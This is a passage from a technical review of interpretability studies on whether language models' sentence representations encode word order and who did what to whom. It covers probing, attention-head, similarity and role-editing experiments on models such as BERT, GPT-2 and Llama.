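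They also found that altering a sentence changed the attention patterns less when the position vectors were zero or random. With zero vectors, this follows from the proof that, in bare attention, reordering the words can only reorder the attention weights. The result therefore doesn't show how much the normal model relies on position.

In *Probing Syntax in Large Language Models*, Diego-Simón, Chemla and colleagues (2025) examined the trained probes themselves. They used probes that place grammatically linked words close together, as Vigneaux and colleagues later did, and trained them on Mistral-7B, Llama-2-7B and BERT-large.

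The probes tended to link nearby words. In simple sentences such as "The mouse quickly and silently moves", a gap of three words between subject and verb lowered accuracy by about 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1. When a phrase such as "by the cat" separated "the mouse" from its verb, one of the probes often linked the verb to "cat" and was wrong more often than right. Accuracy also fell for deeply nested structures, but it changed little with how predictable the words were.

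Even so, the probes found grammatical links far more accurately than the raw vectors or a rule based on distance alone. Their tendency to link nearby words is also evidence of sensitivity to local order, which a bag of words doesn't record. The errors are harder to interpret because they could come from the probes' training data, in which most links join neighbouring words, from an encoding that linear probes can't read, or from the language model itself.

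### Does the sentence vector reflect who did what?

In *Do Large Language Models know who did what to whom?*, Denning, Guo and colleagues (2025) asked whether thematic roles strongly influence a sentence's overall representation. They wrote 94 sentences in which either participant could plausibly act on the other, such as "The lawyer saved the author", and four variations of each. They measured the cosine similarity between the vectors for the original and each variation in BERT, GPT-2, Llama 2 (7 billion parameters) and Persimmon (8 billion). They took the vector from the special marker token in BERT and from the full stop in the other models.

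The table lists the variations from most to least similar to the original. This order was the same in all four models. The word-count column gives the cosine similarity of the two bags of words in the example, calculated as for the PAWS flights. The last column gives about 120 students' ratings of how similar the sentences were.

| Variation | Example | Word-count similarity | Human rating |
|---|---|---|---|
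| Roles swapped | The author saved the lawyer | 1.00 | Lower |
| Passive, same roles | The author was saved by the lawyer | 0.88 | Higher |
| Near-synonyms, same roles | The attorney rescued the writer | 0.57 | Higher |
| Near-synonyms, passive, roles swapped | The attorney was rescued by the writer | 0.50 | Lower |

People rated the sentences by who did what to whom. The models' vectors for two active sentences with opposite meanings were closer than those for an active and a passive sentence with the same meaning. Denning and colleagues conclude that syntax affects these vectors more than thematic roles do.

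If syntax drives the similarity between a model's sentence representations, that would also count against a plain bag of words, because a bag doesn't record sentence structure. For example, "It was the man who gave the milk to the woman" and "It was the woman who the man gave the milk to" have different structures but the same words, so a bag-of-words model would give them identical vectors.

However, the ranking in the table doesn't prove that syntax was responsible. A model with no information about sentence structure would also have put the swapped sentence first, because swapping the roles keeps the same words, while the passive adds "was" and "by".

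A second experiment provided a better test, using 1,200 sentences about one person giving something to another. The sentences had 12 structures, each written with the two people in both roles. Swapping the giver and the receiver leaves a sentence's bag of words unchanged, so a bag-of-words model would give two sentences with different structures the same similarity whether or not their roles matched. When the structures differed in one feature, such as active or passive voice, GPT-2, Llama 2 and Persimmon all gave higher similarity to pairs with matching roles, which shows that their vectors were not plain bags of words.

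The influence of roles was inconsistent, though. When the structures differed in two or three features, Llama 2 and Persimmon showed no reliable difference, and similarity in GPT-2 was higher for pairs with opposite roles. BERT showed no reliable effect of roles in any of these comparisons, whereas people rated pairs with matching roles as more similar in all of them.

### Roles in attention heads and in the full stop

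A small part of a vector might still encode thematic roles without affecting the vector's overall similarity to others. Denning and colleagues therefore trained classifiers on the vectors of two sentences to decide whether the roles matched, and tested them on sentence structures left out of training. Chance was 50%, and most results were below 60%. Classifiers trained on the best layer, which was in GPT-2, averaged about 63%, but their accuracy ranged from 32% to 99.5% depending on the structures left out.

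Attention heads gave much clearer results. The researchers tested all 144 heads in BERT, using only the attention weights between the main words. Several did well, and the best, in layer 11, reached 79% accuracy. It was almost as accurate when the two structures differed in three features (78%) as when they differed in none (80%). In this head, the verb attended more to the agent than to the patient across most structures, whichever was the grammatical subject. For a rough comparison, about 70% of people gave higher similarity ratings to the pair with matching roles.

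The sentence vectors may contain more information than the classifiers' poor results suggest. Suppose a vector's value along one direction is +1 when the man is the giver and −1 when the woman is. Subtracting one sentence's vector from the other's then gives 0 along that direction when the roles match and either +2 or −2 when they don't. The linear classifiers were given these differences, and a single linear boundary can't separate 0 from values on both sides of it. They could therefore miss information that a classifier would find if it only had to identify the giver in one sentence.

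Zhang and McCoy (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations*, ran a simpler test on newer models. They used sentences such as "The actor will see the chef." and trained probes to predict the subject, verb and object from the vector of the full stop alone. The probes were highly accurate for Qwen3-8B, OLMo2-13B and GPT-OSS-20B. A probe given only a bag of words would identify the subject correctly about half the time, because the words alone don't show which of the two people it is.

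The final token's representation can therefore encode who acted on whom. But all of these sentences were active, so the subject was always the first person mentioned. The result shows that the models preserve the order in which people are mentioned, but it doesn't show that they represent the agent the same way in active and passive sentences.

### The lasting influence of shared words

Rizwan, Haider and colleagues (2026), in *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models*, tested whether sentence vectors follow meaning when shared words point the other way. One test item contained these sentences:

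- **Original:** "A child holds a spoon and looks at a cupcake."
- **Paraphrase:** "The child looks at a cupcake while holding a spoon."
- **Distractor:** "A child looks at a spoon and holds a cupcake."

A model passed if the original and the paraphrase were closer to each other than either was to the distractor. The distractor in this example has exactly the same words as the original, so a bag-of-words model would fail. Other distractors replaced a word, such as "inside" with "outside", so they didn't test word order.

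The researchers applied the test to every layer of Llama 3.2, Gemma 3 and two text-embedding models. In the ordinary language models, shared words caused errors in every layer, though fewer in the later ones. Further training to follow instructions helped only in the upper half of the network. The embedding models were nearly perfect when the distractor named a different person or place, but did much worse when it only changed who did what or which object had which property.

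Around the middle of the network, a probe had the most difficulty identifying which word each vector came from, and the vectors also represented meaning poorly. Both kinds of information became easier to recover in later layers. A layer that has lost information about individual words has therefore not necessarily replaced it with sentence meaning.

Shared wording can also affect what a model writes. Rizwan and colleagues changed a model's weights to replace one stored fact, then tested the model on prompts about other facts. Its most likely answer changed on 56.6% of the prompts worded like the prompt for the edited fact and 49.3% of those worded differently. But the similarly worded prompts also kept most of the original's word order, so the difference doesn't show whether the words or their order were responsible.

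### Comparing representations across models

Models with different designs may still agree about which sentences are alike. Wu and Khosla (2026), in *Scale, Drivers, and Limits of Representational Alignment Across Large Language Models*, measured this agreement among 16 models, from BERT and GPT-2 to Llama, Qwen and Mistral models of up to 7 billion parameters. The calculation for two models has three steps:

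1. Average the vectors of all the tokens in each sentence, separately for each model.
2. For each model, calculate how different every pair of sentences is.
3. Calculate the rank correlation between the two models' lists of differences. A value of 1 means that both models rank all the pairs in the same way.

To test the effect of word order, the researchers gave one model intact sentences and the other scrambled ones. For the second model's list, they compared the intact version of one sentence with the scrambled version of another. In the next-to-last layer, average alignment was 0.47 when both models had intact sentences, 0.44 when one had paraphrases, 0.22 when one had scrambled sentences, and 0.21 when one had only the content words and negations, also scrambled.

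In the first layer, the models treated sentences much like bags of words. Scrambled sentences aligned nearly as well as intact ones, and better than paraphrases, which change the words. This agrees with the finding by Papadimitriou and colleagues that early layers mostly reflect the words themselves. Deeper in the network, paraphrases became more like intact sentences and scrambled sentences became less like them. If the models treated sentences as bags of words throughout, scrambling would have had almost no effect, and paraphrasing would have done more harm.

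The fall to 0.22 may not come entirely from lost information about order, because scrambled text is unfamiliar input and the researchers also removed its punctuation. In another experiment, they gave both models the same scrambled lists of content words, and alignment was 0.38. They used different sentences for this, so the figures are only roughly comparable, but alignment is evidently much higher when both models receive scrambled text than when one receives scrambled text and the other receives normal text.

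Swapping the participants in a sentence, such as changing "The president advised the doctor" to "The doctor advised the president", had almost no effect on alignment. Wu and Khosla infer that the agreement between models on such sentences depends largely on shared words. Changes such as turning "Nobody is riding the bicycle" into "A person is riding the bicycle" lowered alignment from 0.43 to 0.18, but they replaced words, so they don't isolate the effect of order.

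The measure is also poorly suited to detecting a role swap, because it compares a sentence only with other sentences, not with its own altered version. The sentence about the president and the doctor is roughly equally far from one about a rolling ball, whichever of them gave the advice. A model could therefore represent the two versions quite differently and still show almost no change in alignment.

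### Changing order inside the network

Denning and colleagues left the question of whether their role-sensitive heads affect the model's output to future work, and Rizwan and colleagues caution that their probes don't establish a cause. Researchers can test for a cause by changing a representation inside the network while keeping the input the same, then checking whether the output changes accordingly.

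McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, did this using an explicit account of how a vector could store order. Simply adding up one vector per word would lose the order, so their account first combines each word with its role in the sentence:

h = W(Σ fᵢ ⊗ rᵢ) + b

Here fᵢ is the vector for a word and rᵢ is the vector for its role, such as subject or object. ⊗ multiplies every number in one vector by every number in the other. W and b transform the total into the vector h.

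For example, let "dog" be 3, "man" be 5, the subject role be (1, 0) and the object role be (0, 1). If we leave out the verb, "dog bites man" becomes 3 × (1, 0) + 5 × (0, 1) = (3, 5), and "man bites dog" becomes (5, 3). Adding the words without their roles would give 8 for both. In a real network, W mixes these numbers, so no single number represents the subject, but a linear probe can often still recover the subject.

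The researchers fitted this formula to the vectors of several kinds of network, including seven large language models. When they replaced a network's own vectors with those from the formula, its behaviour changed little. The formula also worked for combinations of word and role that were missing from the sentences used to fit it, such as "scientist" as the subject. The networks therefore seem to combine words and roles systematically, without a separate code for every pair.

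The researchers then edited the roles directly. In the representation of "the clever doctor helped the lawyer", they moved "clever" from the subject to the object, and the network behaved as if its input had been "the doctor helped the clever lawyer". The two sentences have the same bag of words, so the output depended on how the words were arranged. This is stronger evidence than a successful probe, but the researchers chose tasks where structure matters. The result doesn't show how often a model relies on these roles when processing ordinary text.

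*Separating Syntax from Language* (2026) tests whether particular attention heads in multilingual models control word order separately from the choice of language. While a model was translating into one language, the researchers replaced a head's activity with its average activity during translation into another. For example, an English translation of a phrase might continue with "red" where a Spanish one would continue with the word for "car", because adjectives usually come before nouns in English.

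The model's predictions changed little when the other language had the same word order. When the order differed, the model shifted towards the part of speech that would come next in the other language, but didn't become more likely to write in that language. These heads therefore affect word order in the output. The experiment doesn't test how the model uses the order of the text it reads, which the role edit by McCoy and colleagues addressed.
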